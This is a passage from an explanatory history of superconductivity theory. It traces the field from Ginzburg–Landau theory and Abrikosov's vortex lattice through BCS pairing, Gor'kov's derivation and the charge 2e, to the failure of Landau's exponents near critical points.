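per unit of area. With a negative boundary energy, a superconductor near Bc could lower its energy by splitting into countless thin layers and letting the field through. Pure metals do nothing of the kind. When they do divide into normal and superconducting regions, the regions are thick, as one would expect if boundaries cost energy. To get the sign right, users of the London theory had to add a large positive energy by hand, and Ginzburg saw no basis for it.

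### An order parameter of unknown meaning

Landau tried to write a free energy for superconductors in 1933, four years before his general theory. He used the current as the variable, with a squared term that changed sign at Tc and a positive fourth-power term. This correctly predicted the jump in specific heat. It also predicted that the current would grow as the square root of Tc − T, which seemed to disagree with the data, and Bloch's proof ruled out a spontaneous current. The same polynomial later worked for magnets, but the current was the wrong variable for superconductors.

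In 1950 Landau and Ginzburg chose a different order parameter. Fritz London had suggested that a superconductor behaves like one enormous atom, with a single quantum state extending through the metal. Following this idea, they used a complex number ψ, with a magnitude and a phase angle θ, that varies from place to place like a quantum wave function. They related |ψ|² to the density of superconducting electrons, but could not say what ψ was the wave function of. Abrikosov (2003), in *Type II Superconductors and the Vortex Lattice*, calls the choice "a stroke of genius", since nobody then knew of anything in a metal that all the electrons could share.

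Turning the phase by the same angle everywhere leaves the energy unchanged, so the free energy can contain only even powers of |ψ|. Per unit of volume it is

F = Fₙ + a(T − Tc)|ψ|² + b|ψ|⁴ + (1/2m\*) |(−iħ∇ − e\*A)ψ|² + B²/2μ₀.

Fₙ is the free energy of the normal metal, and the next two terms are Landau's 1937 polynomial. The fourth term raises the free energy when ψ varies in space. Ginzburg and Landau took its form from the kinetic energy in Schrödinger's equation for a charged particle. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and A is the vector potential, whose curl is the magnetic field B. The last term is the energy of the field.

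Kadanoff (2013), in *Slippery Wave Functions V2.01*, points out that a, b, the mass m\* and the charge e\* were all unknown. The mass did not matter, because changing it only rescales ψ, which nobody can measure directly. Ginzburg and Landau saw no reason for the charge, which did matter, to differ from the electron's, but it is twice as large.

Minimizing F with respect to both ψ and A yields two equations:

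(1/2m\*)(−iħ∇ − e\*A)²ψ + a(T − Tc)ψ + 2b|ψ|²ψ = 0,

j = (e\*/m\*) |ψ|² (ħ∇θ − e\*A).

The first equation determines how strong the superconductivity is at each point, and the second determines the current. Where |ψ| is uniform, the curl of the second equation is the London equation with |ψ|² in place of nₛ, so the London theory is a special case.

Deep inside the metal the first equation gives |ψ|² = a(Tc − T)/2b, as in any Landau theory. Where something suppresses ψ, it recovers over a distance

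ξ = ħ/√(2m\*a(Tc − T)),

the coherence length. The field still falls off over λ, which now equals √(m\*/μ₀e\*²|ψ|²). Both lengths grow without limit as T approaches Tc, but in the same proportion. Their ratio

κ = λ/ξ

is therefore a constant of the material, at least near Tc, where the theory strictly applies. In a typical pure metal λ is about 50 nanometres and ξ about 300, so κ is about 0.17.

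Because ψ could now respond to the field, the theory covered the cases where the London theory had failed. It predicted, for example, that a thick film loses superconductivity abruptly as the field rises, while a film thinner than about 2.2λ loses it continuously. Nikolai Zavaritskii in Moscow measured the critical fields of films of various thicknesses, and both the values and the change from abrupt to continuous loss agreed with the theory.

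### Why the boundary energy changes sign

At the edge of a normal region, the field falls off over a distance λ, which lowers the energy, while ψ rises from zero over a distance ξ, which raises it because superconductivity lowers the metal's energy only slightly where ψ is small. The net energy of the boundary is positive if ξ is much longer than λ, and negative, as in the London theory, if λ is much longer than ξ.

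To find the exact crossover, write f for |ψ| divided by its value deep inside the superconductor and h for B/Bc. Hakim, Lemaître and Mallick, in *Giant vortices in the Ginzburg-Landau description of superconductivity*, give the boundary energy as an integral, which in ordinary units is

σ = (Bc²/2μ₀) ∫ [(1 − h)² − f⁴] dx.

It vanishes if h = 1 − f² at every point, that is, if the field weakens exactly in step with the growth of f². The question is whether the Ginzburg–Landau equations allow this. With x measured in units of λ, and A in units that make its slope equal to h/√2, they become

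f″/κ² = f³ − f + A²f and A″ = f²A,

where each prime stands for one differentiation. If h = 1 − f², then A′ = (1 − f²)/√2. Differentiating this and comparing it with the second equation gives f′ = −Af/√2. Differentiating once more gives

2f″ = f³ − f + A²f.

This agrees with the first equation only if 1/κ² = 2, so the boundary energy is zero at κ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The energy is positive for smaller κ and negative for larger κ.

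Ginzburg and Landau found this value in their 1950 paper and noticed that a negative boundary energy makes the uniform state unstable, but did not pursue this. The data on pure metals gave small values of κ, and they wrote that the opposite limit "does not offer any intrinsic interest" (quoted by Blatter and Geshkenbein). Superconducting alloys were known to behave oddly in magnetic fields, but Ginzburg admits that he and Landau, like many others, regarded alloys as an "unsavory business".

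### Abrikosov's vortices

Zavaritskii's superior, Alexander Shalnikov, suspected that metal evaporated onto glass at room temperature gathers into droplets, and told him to keep the glass at the temperature of liquid helium. The new, more uniform films did not fit the theory. Alexei Abrikosov, a university friend of Zavaritskii's, was reluctant to give up equations that had worked so well, and in 1952 he calculated what they predict for the neglected case, κ above 1/√2. The results matched the new films.

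Abrikosov kept the theory by moving its one free parameter into a range that Ginzburg and Landau had set aside. That change alone could look like an ad hoc fix, but the same range had further consequences, which he worked out for bulk metal in 1953.

He started at high fields, where ψ is just beginning to appear and is so small that the term in |ψ|²ψ is negligible. What remains of the first equation is Schrödinger's equation for a charged particle in a uniform magnetic field. Its lowest energy is ħe\*B/2m\*, and a superconducting solution exists once a(Tc − T) is larger than this. That happens below an upper critical field

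Bc₂ = ħ/(e\*ξ²) = √2 κBc.

For κ below 1/√2, this field is below Bc, so the metal abruptly becomes superconducting before the applied field drops that far. For larger κ, it is above Bc. A material with κ = 10 starts to superconduct at 14 times the field that the difference in free energy alone would allow.

The simplified equation has many solutions, each a narrow superconducting region that can be anywhere in the metal. Since the equation is linear, any sum of these solutions is also a solution. Abrikosov expected a regular arrangement, because no place in the metal differs from any other, and he used the neglected fourth-power term to choose among the candidates. The energy is lowest when the average of |ψ|⁴, divided by the square of the average of |ψ|², is smallest. This ratio is 1.18 for a square lattice and 1.16 for a triangular one, so the triangular lattice has the lower energy. *On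 Abrikosov Lattice Solutions of the Ginzburg-Landau Equations* (2011) notes that Abrikosov made an error in the calculation and chose the square lattice.

In either lattice ψ is zero at regularly spaced points. These zeros have to be there. In a uniform field the vector potential A keeps growing across the metal, and the phase θ has to change along with it to keep the current from growing too. But ψ has a single value at each point, so θ can change only by whole turns around a closed loop. The lattice manages this with one turn, or 2π, around each zero. Along the edge of a cell the current adds up to nothing, so the second Ginzburg–Landau equation makes ħ times the change in phase equal to e\* times the magnetic flux Φ through the cell. Hence 2πħ = e\*Φ, and every cell carries the same flux,

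Φ = 2πħ/e\*,

which is 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ tesla square metres for the correct value of e\*. The field therefore fixes the spacing of the zeros. They are about 45 nanometres apart at 1 tesla and about 140 at 0.1 tesla. A current circulates around each zero, which is why physicists call these structures vortices. The metal is practically normal in a core of radius ξ, and the field spreads out to a distance of about λ.

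As the external field falls, the vortices move apart, and below a lower critical field the last ones leave. A superconductor of this kind, now called type II, thus lets the field in gradually between two critical values. Experimenters had seen this gradual transition in the 1930s. In 1935 Wander de Haas and Josina Casimir-Jonker measured two critical fields in an alloy and attributed them to an uneven sample. Lev Shubnikov's group in Kharkov annealed lead–thallium alloys for a long time near their melting point. X-rays then showed no unevenness, but the transition was still gradual. Lacking another explanation, the group suggested in 1937 that a second material must separate out at lower temperatures. Abrikosov later found that his magnetization curves fitted Shubnikov's data very well.

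Landau disagreed with the idea of vortices, and Abrikosov put the work aside. Abrikosov published it in 1957, after Richard Feynman had proposed vortices in superfluid helium and Landau had accepted the idea. The paper attracted little notice, even in English translation, until the early 1960s, when other researchers found alloys and compounds that stay superconducting in very strong magnetic fields. Many experimenters still doubted that vortices could form a lattice that did not match the crystal's own. Neutron diffraction revealed the vortex lattice in 1964. In 1967 Uwe Essmann and Hermann Träuble made the vortices visible by letting fine magnetic particles settle where the field lines leave the surface. They saw a triangular lattice, as the correct solution of the 1950 equations requires.

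## What did the mechanism of superconductivity add?

By 1957 physicists could use the Ginzburg–Landau equations and a few measured constants to calculate how a superconductor behaves in a magnetic field. But they could not explain why a metal becomes superconducting, why this happens at a few kelvin rather than a few hundred, or why lead superconducts and copper, a much better conductor, does not.

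### Mechanisms that failed

Schmalian reviews attempts by some of the century's best-known physicists to answer these questions. In 1922 Einstein suggested that supercurrents run along closed chains of molecules, with electrons passing from one molecule to the next. The chains of one metal should end where another metal begins, so he expected no supercurrent to cross between two different superconductors. Kamerlingh Onnes tested this with lead and tin, and the current crossed. Einstein's paper appeared with a postscript reporting the result.

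Ten years later Ralph Kronig proposed that the electrons in a superconductor form a rigid crystal that slides through the metal as a whole. Niels Bohr had a similar idea, but withdrew his article at the proof stage after Felix Bloch criticized it. Kronig had overestimated the quantum motion that was supposed to keep the electron crystal from catching on the ions. In 1933 Léon Brillouin described supercurrents as unstable states that take extremely long to decay. Gorter and Casimir's evidence that superconductivity is an equilibrium state ruled this out a year later. By then theorists were quoting Bloch's joke that the only provable theorem about superconductivity is that every theory of it can be disproved.

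After the war, Werner Heisenberg tried to derive superconductivity from the electrical repulsion between electrons. He took zero resistance as the basic fact, and his derivation of the London equation assumed, without saying so, that the metal initially contained no magnetic field. Max Born and Kai Chia Cheng claimed to have found a spontaneous current, which Bloch's theorem rules out. In the 1950s, Richard Feynman started from the right forces and calculated their effects very accurately, but his result still described an ordinary metal.

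The phenomenological theories helped physicists reject proposed mechanisms. Anyone who accepted the London equation and the thermodynamics could see what was wrong with Brillouin's theory or Heisenberg's. But the phenomenological theories gave little help in finding a force that could hold the superconducting state together.

### A clue from isotopes

In 1950 Emanuel Maxwell in Washington and Bernard Serin's group at Rutgers University compared samples of mercury made from different isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. When the average atomic mass M rose from 199.5 to 203.4, the critical temperature Tc fell from 4.185 K to 4.146 K. M increased by 2% and Tc dropped by 1%, as expected if Tc is proportional to 1/√M.

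The mass of the nucleus has almost no effect on the forces between electrons and ions, but it does affect how fast the ions vibrate, since a mass on a spring has a frequency proportional to 1/√M. So the vibrations of the crystal had to be involved in superconductivity. Herbert Fröhlich had predicted the isotope effect from a theory based on these vibrations, and he and Bardeen each concluded in 1950 that the vibrations make electrons attract one another.

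An electron moving through a metal pulls the positive ions near its path slightly together. The ions are heavy and take about 10⁻¹³ seconds to spring back. In that time the electron, moving at about a thousand kilometres a second, travels some 100 nanometres, and the patch of extra positive charge it leaves behind can attract a second electron. Because of the delay, the two electrons do not have to come close enough to repel each other strongly.

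Electrons attract each other only if they exchange an energy ħω smaller than ħω₀, where ω₀ is the natural frequency of the ions. Like any driven oscillator, the ions respond in proportion to 1/(ω₀² − ω²), where ω is the frequency of the push. If ω is larger than ω₀, the response changes sign and the ions add to the repulsion.

This still did not explain superconductivity. Schrieffer's Nobel lecture, *Macroscopic Quantum Phenomena from Pairing in Superconductors* (1972), reports that becoming superconducting lowers a metal's energy by only about 10⁻⁸ electronvolts per electron, while calculations of its total energy were uncertain by about one electronvolt per electron. Theorists therefore could not calculate the energies of the normal and superconducting states and subtract. They had to assume that nearly everything was the same in the two states and look for the one thing that differed.

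### Two electrons above a full sea

No two electrons can occupy the same quantum state. At absolute zero the electrons in a metal therefore fill the states from the lowest energy up to a level called the Fermi energy. Only the electrons near that level can respond to a weak force, because the others have no empty states close to them in energy.

In 1956 Leon Cooper, whom Bardeen had recruited from particle physics, considered two extra electrons with opposite momenta above this full sea. He let them attract each other if each was within kΘ of the Fermi energy. The Debye temperature Θ corresponds to the fastest vibrations of the crystal and is typically a few hundred kelvin. If ε is the energy of each electron above the Fermi energy, Schrödinger's equation has a solution in which the two are bound with energy W when

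1 = g ∫ dε / (2ε + W),

with the integral running from 0 to kΘ. The pure number g combines the strength of the attraction with the number of electron states near the Fermi energy.

As W goes to zero, the integral grows without limit. However small g is, some value of W therefore satisfies the equation, and for weak attraction it is

W ≈ 2kΘ e^(−2/g).

In empty space, two particles that attract each other weakly do not bind, because there are very few states at low energies. In a metal, other electrons already fill the low-energy states, so the pair must start from an energy at which states are plentiful. Any net attraction therefore makes the normal state unstable.

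Cooper's calculation had an obvious weakness, since it treated two electrons as special and all the others as a fixed background. The pairs would also be about a micrometre across. Electrons that take part in the pairing are only about ten nanometres apart, so the volume of one pair contains the centres of roughly a million other pairs. Pairs that overlap this much cannot behave like separate molecules in a gas, and it seemed that constant collisions would break them up.

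### A state for all the electrons

Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer needed a single quantum state for all the electrons in which the attraction always lowers the energy. If they combined arrangements of electrons freely, the contributions had random signs and cancelled. They noticed that the signs agree if electrons occupy their states only in pairs, so that whenever one electron has momentum p and spin up, another has momentum −p and spin down. All pairs then have zero total momentum and can scatter into one another's states.

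At the end of January 1957 Schrieffer, then Bardeen's graduate student, found a way to write this down. So many pairs scatter into and out of each pair of states that whether it is full at a given instant should hardly depend on the others. He therefore gave each one its own probability of being full. Minimizing the energy gives that probability as

½ [1 − ε/√(ε² + Δ²)],

where ε is now negative below the Fermi energy. Well below that level the states are full and well above it they are empty, as in a normal metal, but the change from one to the other is gradual, over an energy range of about Δ.

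An unpaired electron blocks a pair of states that the other electrons could have used. Creating an unpaired electron takes an energy of √(ε² + Δ²), which is at least Δ, the energy gap. Breaking a pair takes at least 2Δ because it leaves two unpaired electrons.

The size of the gap follows from an equation much like Cooper's. At absolute zero it is

1 = g ∫ dε / √(ε² + Δ²), so that Δ₀ ≈ 2kΘ e^(−1/g).

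The exponent is half of Cooper's, because states below the Fermi energy now take part as well. Heat breaks some of the pairs, which blocks states and weakens the binding of the rest, and the gap closes completely at

Tc = 1.13 Θ e^(−1/g).

For Θ = 500 K and g = 1/3, this gives 28 K. Ginzburg uses a simpler version without the factor 1.13 and gets 25 K. He points out that by 1973, after decades of searching for better superconductors, researchers had reached only 23 to 24 K, in a compound of niobium and germanium. With g = 0.2 the formula gives 3.8 K, and with g = 0.1 less than 0.03 K. Low critical temperatures, and metals like copper in which nobody has found superconductivity, therefore no longer needed separate explanations. The vibrations that bind the pairs also scatter electrons in a warm metal, so a very good conductor can be a poor candidate for a superconductor.

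The formula also explains the isotope effect, because Θ is proportional to 1/√M. It also explains why Feynman failed. He used perturbation theory, which adds up corrections in powers of the interaction, but every coefficient in the expansion of e^(−1/g) around g = 0 is zero, so more accuracy would not have helped him.

A current can flow without resistance because slowing it down electron by electron would require breaking pairs, and at low speeds the moving electrons don't have enough energy to do that. Schrieffer adds that a current in a ring could decay only if all the pairs changed their motion together, which practically never happens through random fluctuation.

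### How much did the older theories help?

Schrieffer says that earlier workers' insight was "of significant aid in our own work", and his lecture makes it possible to be fairly specific about which insight. In 1935 Fritz London had asked what the electrons' wave function would have to do for the London equation to hold. In quantum mechanics, the current in a magnetic field has one part that depends on how the wave function varies and another proportional to the vector potential A. If the field leaves the wave function unchanged, the first part stays at zero and the current density is

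j = −(nₛe²/m) A,

whose curl is the London equation. London called this property rigidity. An energy gap makes it plausible, because a weak field cannot easily mix in states that cost a finite energy.

London later described superconductivity as a condensation of the electrons' momenta, with the same average momentum over long distances. The pairing of opposite momenta matches this description. In 1953 Brian Pippard concluded from measurements on pure metals that a disturbance at one point affects the superconducting electrons up to about a micrometre away. By the uncertainty principle, this length corresponds to a spread in momentum of about a ten-thousandth of the electrons' momentum at the Fermi energy, so only about one electron in ten thousand should be involved. If each gains about kTc, or 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, the average over all electrons is 10⁻⁸ electronvolts, as observed.

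Schrieffer lists the Ginzburg–Landau theory among the important advances, but no step in his account of the derivation uses ψ. Ginzburg had set out definite requirements for a future microscopic theory in a 1952 review, which Maksimov (2010) discusses in *Ginzburg–Landau and a bit on others*.

A participant's recollection fifteen years later may well make the work seem more direct than it was. Still, it suggests that the three men learned from phenomenology which length and energy scales to examine and what their theory had to reproduce. But the idea of an attraction came from the isotope experiments and from Fröhlich's and Bardeen's work on vibrations, and the idea of pairs came from Cooper's calculation.

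### From the gap to Ginzburg and Landau's ψ

The 1957 theory, usually called BCS theory after its authors' initials, described a pure and uniform metal. Its authors recognized nothing in it as ψ. Lev Gor'kov, a junior member of Landau's group in Moscow, connected the theory to ψ.

Gor'kov (2011), in *Developing BCS ideas in the former Soviet Union*, recalls that nobody in the group had paid attention to Cooper's paper or to the first short BCS announcement. In October 1957 Nikolai Bogolyubov presented his own version of the theory at Landau's seminar. Landau kept asking for the physics behind the formalism, and was satisfied only after a break, when Bogolyubov repeated Cooper's calculation on the blackboard. While listening, Gor'kov realized that bound pairs of electrons behave in some ways like bosons, particles that can share a single quantum state, and decided to build that into the equations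 from the start.

His equations allow Δ to vary from place to place, and to have a phase as well as a magnitude. In February 1959 he submitted the paper in which Gor'kov (1959), in *Microscopic Derivation of the Ginzburg-Landau Equations in the Theory of Superconductivity*, recovered the theory of 1950. Close to Tc the gap is small, so he could expand in powers of Δ and keep the first few terms. For a uniform metal the result is

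F = Fₙ + D [ (T − Tc)|Δ|²/Tc + 0.0533 |Δ|⁴/(kTc)² ].

D is the number of electron states of one spin direction per unit of energy and volume at the Fermi energy. The expansion is Landau's polynomial, with a = D/Tc and b = 0.0533 D/(kTc)². When Δ varies slowly, the expansion also contains a term proportional to the square of its gradient, as Ginzburg and Landau had assumed. Their ψ is Δ multiplied by a constant that depends on the metal.

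The derivation also showed that the 1950 equations hold only when Δ is small compared with kTc and changes little over the size of a pair. Both conditions are met near Tc. As the metal warms toward Tc, the size of a pair stays about the same, while the coherence length, the distance over which ψ varies, grows without limit. *Microscopic Derivation of Ginzburg-Landau Theory and the BCS Critical Temperature Shift* (2021) expresses the second condition as a small number h, the ratio of the microscopic length scale to the macroscopic one. Gor'kov's derivation does not justify using the equations far below Tc.

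Mathematicians took another half-century to turn his argument into a fully rigorous proof, first given in *Microscopic Derivation of Ginzburg-Landau Theory* (2011). The proof assumed that only one type of superconductivity is present, and *Multi-component Ginzburg-Landau theory* (2015) studied cases with several.

Gor'kov could now calculate κ, the ratio of penetration depth to coherence length, which Ginzburg and Landau had taken from measurements of superconductors. For a pure metal, κ depends on Tc and on the momentum and velocity of electrons at the Fermi energy. Ordinary estimates of these quantities give a κ of about 0.14 for tin and 1.0 for niobium. Superconductors with κ above 0.71 are type II. The formula allows pure metals to exceed this value, and Gor'kov correctly predicted that niobium could be type II.

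Alloys, which Ginzburg and Landau had avoided as messy, turned out to be simple too. When impurities scatter the electrons often enough, κ depends only on the specific heat and electrical conductivity of the normal metal. It is inversely proportional to the conductivity, so more impurities mean a higher κ. Because both properties can be measured above Tc, an experimenter can estimate from them how an alloy will behave as a superconductor in a magnetic field.

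### The charge of ψ

The constant e\* in the Ginzburg–Landau equations, which measures how strongly ψ responds to the vector potential, was a clue to the mechanism. Ginzburg and Landau argued about it for years. Ginzburg suspected from the start that it was an effective charge and might differ from the electron's charge e. Landau saw no reason for it to differ. As a compromise, they wrote in the 1950 paper only that they had no grounds for treating e\* as different from e. Blatter and Geshkenbein read this as accepting that e\* might have another value.

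Ginzburg then looked for the answer in the data. The equations relate κ to quantities that experimenters can measure:

κ = √2 e\* Bc λ²/ħ.

Suppose that a metal has a critical field Bc of 0.02 tesla and a penetration depth λ of 50 nanometres at some temperature near Tc. If e\* = e, then κ is 0.11, and if e\* = 2e, it is 0.21. The value of κ also affects other measurements, such as how far the metal can supercool, staying normal after the field has dropped below Bc. The lowest field for supercooling is √2 κBc, which is 15% of Bc for the smaller charge and 30% for the larger one. From supercooling and several similar effects, Ginzburg concluded that e\* was between 2e and 3e.

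Landau had an objection. An effective charge, like the effective mass of an electron in a semiconductor, would presumably depend on temperature, pressure and composition. These can differ from place to place, so e\* would vary too, and that would make the equations inconsistent. The vector potential is partly a matter of convention, since adding the gradient of any function χ to A leaves the magnetic field unchanged. The current must not depend on this choice, a requirement known as gauge invariance. In the Ginzburg–Landau theory the current is proportional to

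ħ∇θ − e\*A,

where θ is the phase of ψ. If A changes by ∇χ and e\* is constant, a shift of θ by e\*χ/ħ cancels the change exactly. If e\* varies, the shift leaves a remainder χ∇e\*, and the predicted current depends on an arbitrary function.

Ginzburg had no answer to Landau's objection, and with Landau's permission he published it alongside his own estimate. BCS theory resolved the disagreement by showing that electrons form pairs which share a quantum state, so e\* is 2e in every superconductor. In Gor'kov's equations, the factor of two appears because turning the phase of each electron by some angle turns the phase of Δ by twice that angle. Landau was right that the charge must be universal and Ginzburg was right that it was not e, but it hadn't occurred to either of them that both could be true. Ginzburg wrote that he was disappointed by this blindness, though not ashamed of it.

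In hindsight, a short argument could have led from the data to electron pairs. If e\* is universal and belongs to a group of whole electrons, the data allow a group of two or three. A group of three obeys the same exclusion rule as a single electron, so many such groups could not share a state, which leaves two. Ginzburg had noted in 1952 that a gas of charged bosons would be a superconductor, and others had suggested electron pairs before Cooper did. But electrons repel each other, so an attraction that could bind them into pairs was not an obvious assumption. The fit was also loose, because the penetration depth λ enters the formula squared, and a 10% error in it changes the estimate of e\* by about 20%.

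The magnetic flux trapped in a superconducting tube allowed a much cleaner measurement of e\*. This flux must be a whole multiple of 2πħ/e\*, for the same reason that each of Abrikosov's vortices carries exactly that amount. The formula does not involve the penetration depth or any other property of the metal. Fritz London had predicted that the flux would come in such multiples, but with the single charge e in place of e\*.

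In 1961 Bascom Deaver and William Fairbank in the United States, and Robert Doll and Martin Näbauer in Germany, measured the steps with superconducting tubes about ten micrometres across. In such a tube, one step for a charge of 2e corresponds to a field of about 26 microtesla, roughly half the Earth's. Both teams found steps of this size, half as large as London had expected.

Schrieffer explains that London considered only states in which the whole superfluid rotates without changing its internal structure. In these states, both electrons in a pair gain the same number of units of angular momentum, so the pair's total is always even. London left out the states in which one electron gains one unit more than its partner, which makes the total odd. These states have equally low energy, and including them doubles the number of allowed flux values.

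An experimenter with good enough equipment could have found 2e this way before 1957, without knowing the mechanism. It would have been an unusually good clue because the charge of a group of electrons can only take a few values. Other fitted constants, such as Tc and κ, are much less informative because they can have almost any value, and many different mechanisms could have produced the same ones. The mass m\* provides no information because it has no measurable effect.

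### The jump in specific heat

The specific heat of a superconductor rises suddenly as the metal cools through Tc. In Landau's theory the jump is a²Tc/2b, and a and b have to come from measurements. The critical field near Tc depends on the same combination of constants. If B′ is the slope of the critical field against temperature at Tc, the jump per unit of volume is

Tc B′²/μ₀.

A physicist can thus predict a thermal property from magnetic measurements, but only from measurements on that superconductor.

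With Gor'kov's values for a and b, the jump in specific heat is 9.38 Dk²Tc. The electrons' specific heat in the normal metal at the same temperature is 6.58 Dk²Tc. The unknown D cancels in the ratio, so the jump should be 1.43 times the normal specific heat in every superconductor to which BCS theory applies. The ratio 2Δ₀/kTc should also be the same in all of them, 3.53, because the gap Δ₀ and Tc contain the same factor Θe^(−1/g).

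| | Jump divided by normal specific heat | 2Δ₀/kTc |
|---|---|---|
| BCS theory | 1.43 | 3.53 |
| Aluminium | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Tin | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Lead | 2.7 | 4.3 |

Gorter and Casimir's two-fluid model had put the first number at 2. It had also predicted a critical field at absolute zero only 3% higher than BCS theory's, although its free energy was wrong. The two theories differ sharply at low temperatures. In BCS theory, the specific heat falls as e^(−Δ₀/kT) because the electrons can absorb heat only by breaking pairs. Experimenters had already found an exponential fall in 1954. Ivar Giaever measured the gap more directly in 1960, using electrons that tunnel through an oxide layer two to three nanometres thick. Between two pieces of very cold tin, for example, hardly any current flows until the voltage reaches about 1.1 millivolts, enough to supply the energy 2Δ₀.

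For lead, the BCS value of the jump is too small by nearly half. Landau's relation between the jump and the critical field still holds for lead, because it follows from thermodynamics alone. The microscopic theory needs less information to predict the jump, but it assumes more, in this case that the attraction is weak. In 1960 Gerasim Eliashberg extended the theory to strong attraction by explicitly including the vibrations and their delay, and the extended theory fits lead as well.

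### What stayed in use

Physicists kept using the 1950 equations after they had a mechanism. The results for Abrikosov's vortices, thin films and boundary energies kept the same form, with 2e replacing an uncertain charge. *Multi-component Ginzburg-Landau theory* calls Ginzburg–Landau theory "ubiquitous" near the critical temperature. It is also easier to use than BCS theory. The BCS state contains both the structure of the pairs and variations across the metal, and *Microscopic Derivation of Ginzburg-Landau Theory* points out that ψ describes only the variations across the metal.

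The older theory's order parameter turned out to be more essential to superconductivity than the energy gap, which had at first seemed to explain why superconductors have no resistance. In 1960 Abrikosov and Gor'kov studied metals with magnetic impurities, which tend to disturb the opposite alignment of the spins in an electron pair. They found that as the concentration of impurities rises, the gap closes slightly before superconductivity disappears. At concentrations in between, the metal can carry a persistent current even though exciting an electron takes no minimum energy. Gor'kov concludes that this ability depends on a nonzero order parameter, not on the gap. The difference had been easy to miss because the two have the same magnitude in a pure metal.

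BCS theory also had a fitted constant, g. The critical temperature Tc depends so strongly on g that lowering g from 0.33 to 0.30 reduces Tc by more than a quarter. In 1957 nobody could calculate g that accurately for a real metal, so physicists measured Tc and inferred g from it. The mechanism explained why critical temperatures are low and how they depend on atomic mass, but physicists could not use it to predict the critical temperature of a particular metal.

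## Why did Landau's theory fail near critical points, and what explained it?

Gor'kov's derivation confirmed that Landau's polynomial works for superconductors close to Tc, but the polynomial fails in that same region for fluids and many magnets. Experimenters had seen signs of this failure before Landau proposed the polynomial.

### The wrong power

Near a continuous transition, several quantities vary as powers of t = |T − Tc|/Tc, the fractional distance from the critical temperature, with exponents called critical exponents. The order parameter, for example, vanishes as t^β. Landau's theory gives β = 1/2 for every material and in any number of dimensions. In the Ising model, β is exactly 1/8 in two dimensions and about 0.326 in three. At t = 0.001, t^β is 0.03 with Landau's exponent, 0.42 with the two-dimensional Ising exponent and 0.10 with the three-dimensional one.

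In 1945 the British chemist Edward Guggenheim collected measurements of the densities of liquid and vapour for eight fluids, among them neon, xenon, nitrogen and methane. When he divided each density and temperature by its value at the critical point, all eight sets of data fell on one curve. His fit, which appears in *Law of corresponding states*, was

ρ(liquid) − ρ(vapour) = (7/2) t^(1/3),

with densities in units of the critical density. Van der Waals's equation, which behaves like Landau's theory near the critical point, gives 4√t. One percent below Tc the two formulas give 0.75 and 0.40, and at a hundredth of a percent 0.16 and 0.04. Landau was right that such different substances have the same exponent, but he had the wrong exponent.

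Both observations predate Guggenheim. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977), in *Critical-point universality and fluids*, recount that Pierre Curie noticed in 1895 how much the magnetization curves of nickel resemble the density curves of carbon dioxide, and that Jules Verschaffelt found in 1900 that the exponents of real fluids differ from those in van der Waals's theory.

Other exponents are wrong too:

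| Quantity near Tc | Landau | Ising model, 2 dimensions | Ising model, 3 dimensions | Measured in fluids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order parameter, t^β | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.326 | 0.321–0.328 |
| Response to a small field, t^(−γ) | 1 | 7/4 | 1.237 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Correlation length, t^(−ν) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.630 | 0.62–0.63 |

The correlation length is the distance over which chance variations in the order parameter tend to go the same way.

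### What the polynomial leaves out

Landau's method finds the one value of η that minimizes the free energy and ignores all the others. In a real material, heat makes η fluctuate from place to place. Usually the fluctuations extend over a few atoms and average out. Near a critical point they grow, and in a fluid they become as large as the wavelength of light, which turns the clear fluid milky. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman 2017) uses Kadanoff's description of this state as droplets of vapour inside droplets of liquid inside larger droplets of vapour, at every size from the molecules up to the correlation length.

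In 1960 Ginzburg worked out when one can neglect the fluctuations. Levelt Sengers (1983), in *The State of the Critical State of Fluids*, puts his criterion in words: the older description fails once the density fluctuations are comparable with the density difference between liquid and vapour. A rough version needs only results from Landau's own theory. Ordering lowers the free energy by a²(Tc − T)²/4b per unit of volume, which is proportional to t². Regions much farther apart than the correlation length ξ fluctuate independently, so consider a patch of size ξ. In d dimensions its volume is proportional to ξ^d, or t^(−d/2). The patch therefore gains an energy proportional to

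t^(2 − d/2)

by ordering, while heat supplies random energy of about kT. In three dimensions the gain shrinks as √t, so close enough to Tc the heat always wins. In more than four dimensions the gain grows as t goes to zero, and Landau's exponents are correct.

Where the trouble starts in three dimensions depends on the material. If ΔC is the jump in specific heat per unit of volume and ξ₀ the correlation length extrapolated back to t = 1, the gain equals kT at

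t = (2k / ΔC ξ₀³)².

In the Weiss magnet described earlier, ΔC is 1.5k per atom and ξ₀ is about one atomic spacing. This gives a t of order one, so no temperature is safely outside the region where the theory fails. In tin, only the electrons near the Fermi energy take part, and ΔC is about 0.0013k per atom. But ξ₀ is around 200 nanometres, and a cube that wide contains some 300 million atoms. The formula gives t ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or about a ten-billionth of a degree from Tc. Nobody can hold a sample's temperature that steady, so the 1950 equations look exact in every experiment on ordinary superconductors. In the copper-oxide superconductors, where the coherence length is only a nanometre or two, experimenters do see fluctuations around Tc.

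BCS theory explains the large ξ₀ by the size of the electron pairs, which overlap so much that each responds to an average over the others, as in Weiss's theory of magnets. But the criterion uses only measurable constants, so a physicist in 1960 who knew nothing of electron pairs could have used it to calculate how close to tin's critical temperature Landau's theory stays accurate.

The same reasoning explains an exception. If the coefficient of η⁴ is zero, the η⁶ term limits the order parameter, which then grows as t^(1/4), and the gain from ordering varies as t^(3/2). In three dimensions, this exactly offsets the growth of the patch, so fluctuations do not overtake the order. Levelt Sengers describes such "tricritical" points in fluid mixtures, where three phases become identical at once. She expects the older theory to hold there.

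### Averaging, rescaling, repeating

Ginzburg's criterion identifies where Landau's exponents fail but does not give the correct ones. In 1965 Benjamin Widom noticed that all the known power laws follow from one assumption, that rescaling t and the external field by suitable factors only multiplies the singular part of the free energy by a constant. Two exponents then determine the rest. For instance, γ = 3ν − 2β in three dimensions, which the Ising values in the table satisfy. In 1967 Anneke Levelt Sengers, Melville Green and Matilde Vicentini-Missoni used the assumption to rescale fluid data. In an updated version of their plot, the data for xenon, carbon dioxide, water and two isotopes of helium fall on one curve. Widom had no physical reason for his assumption, so it was itself phenomenological.

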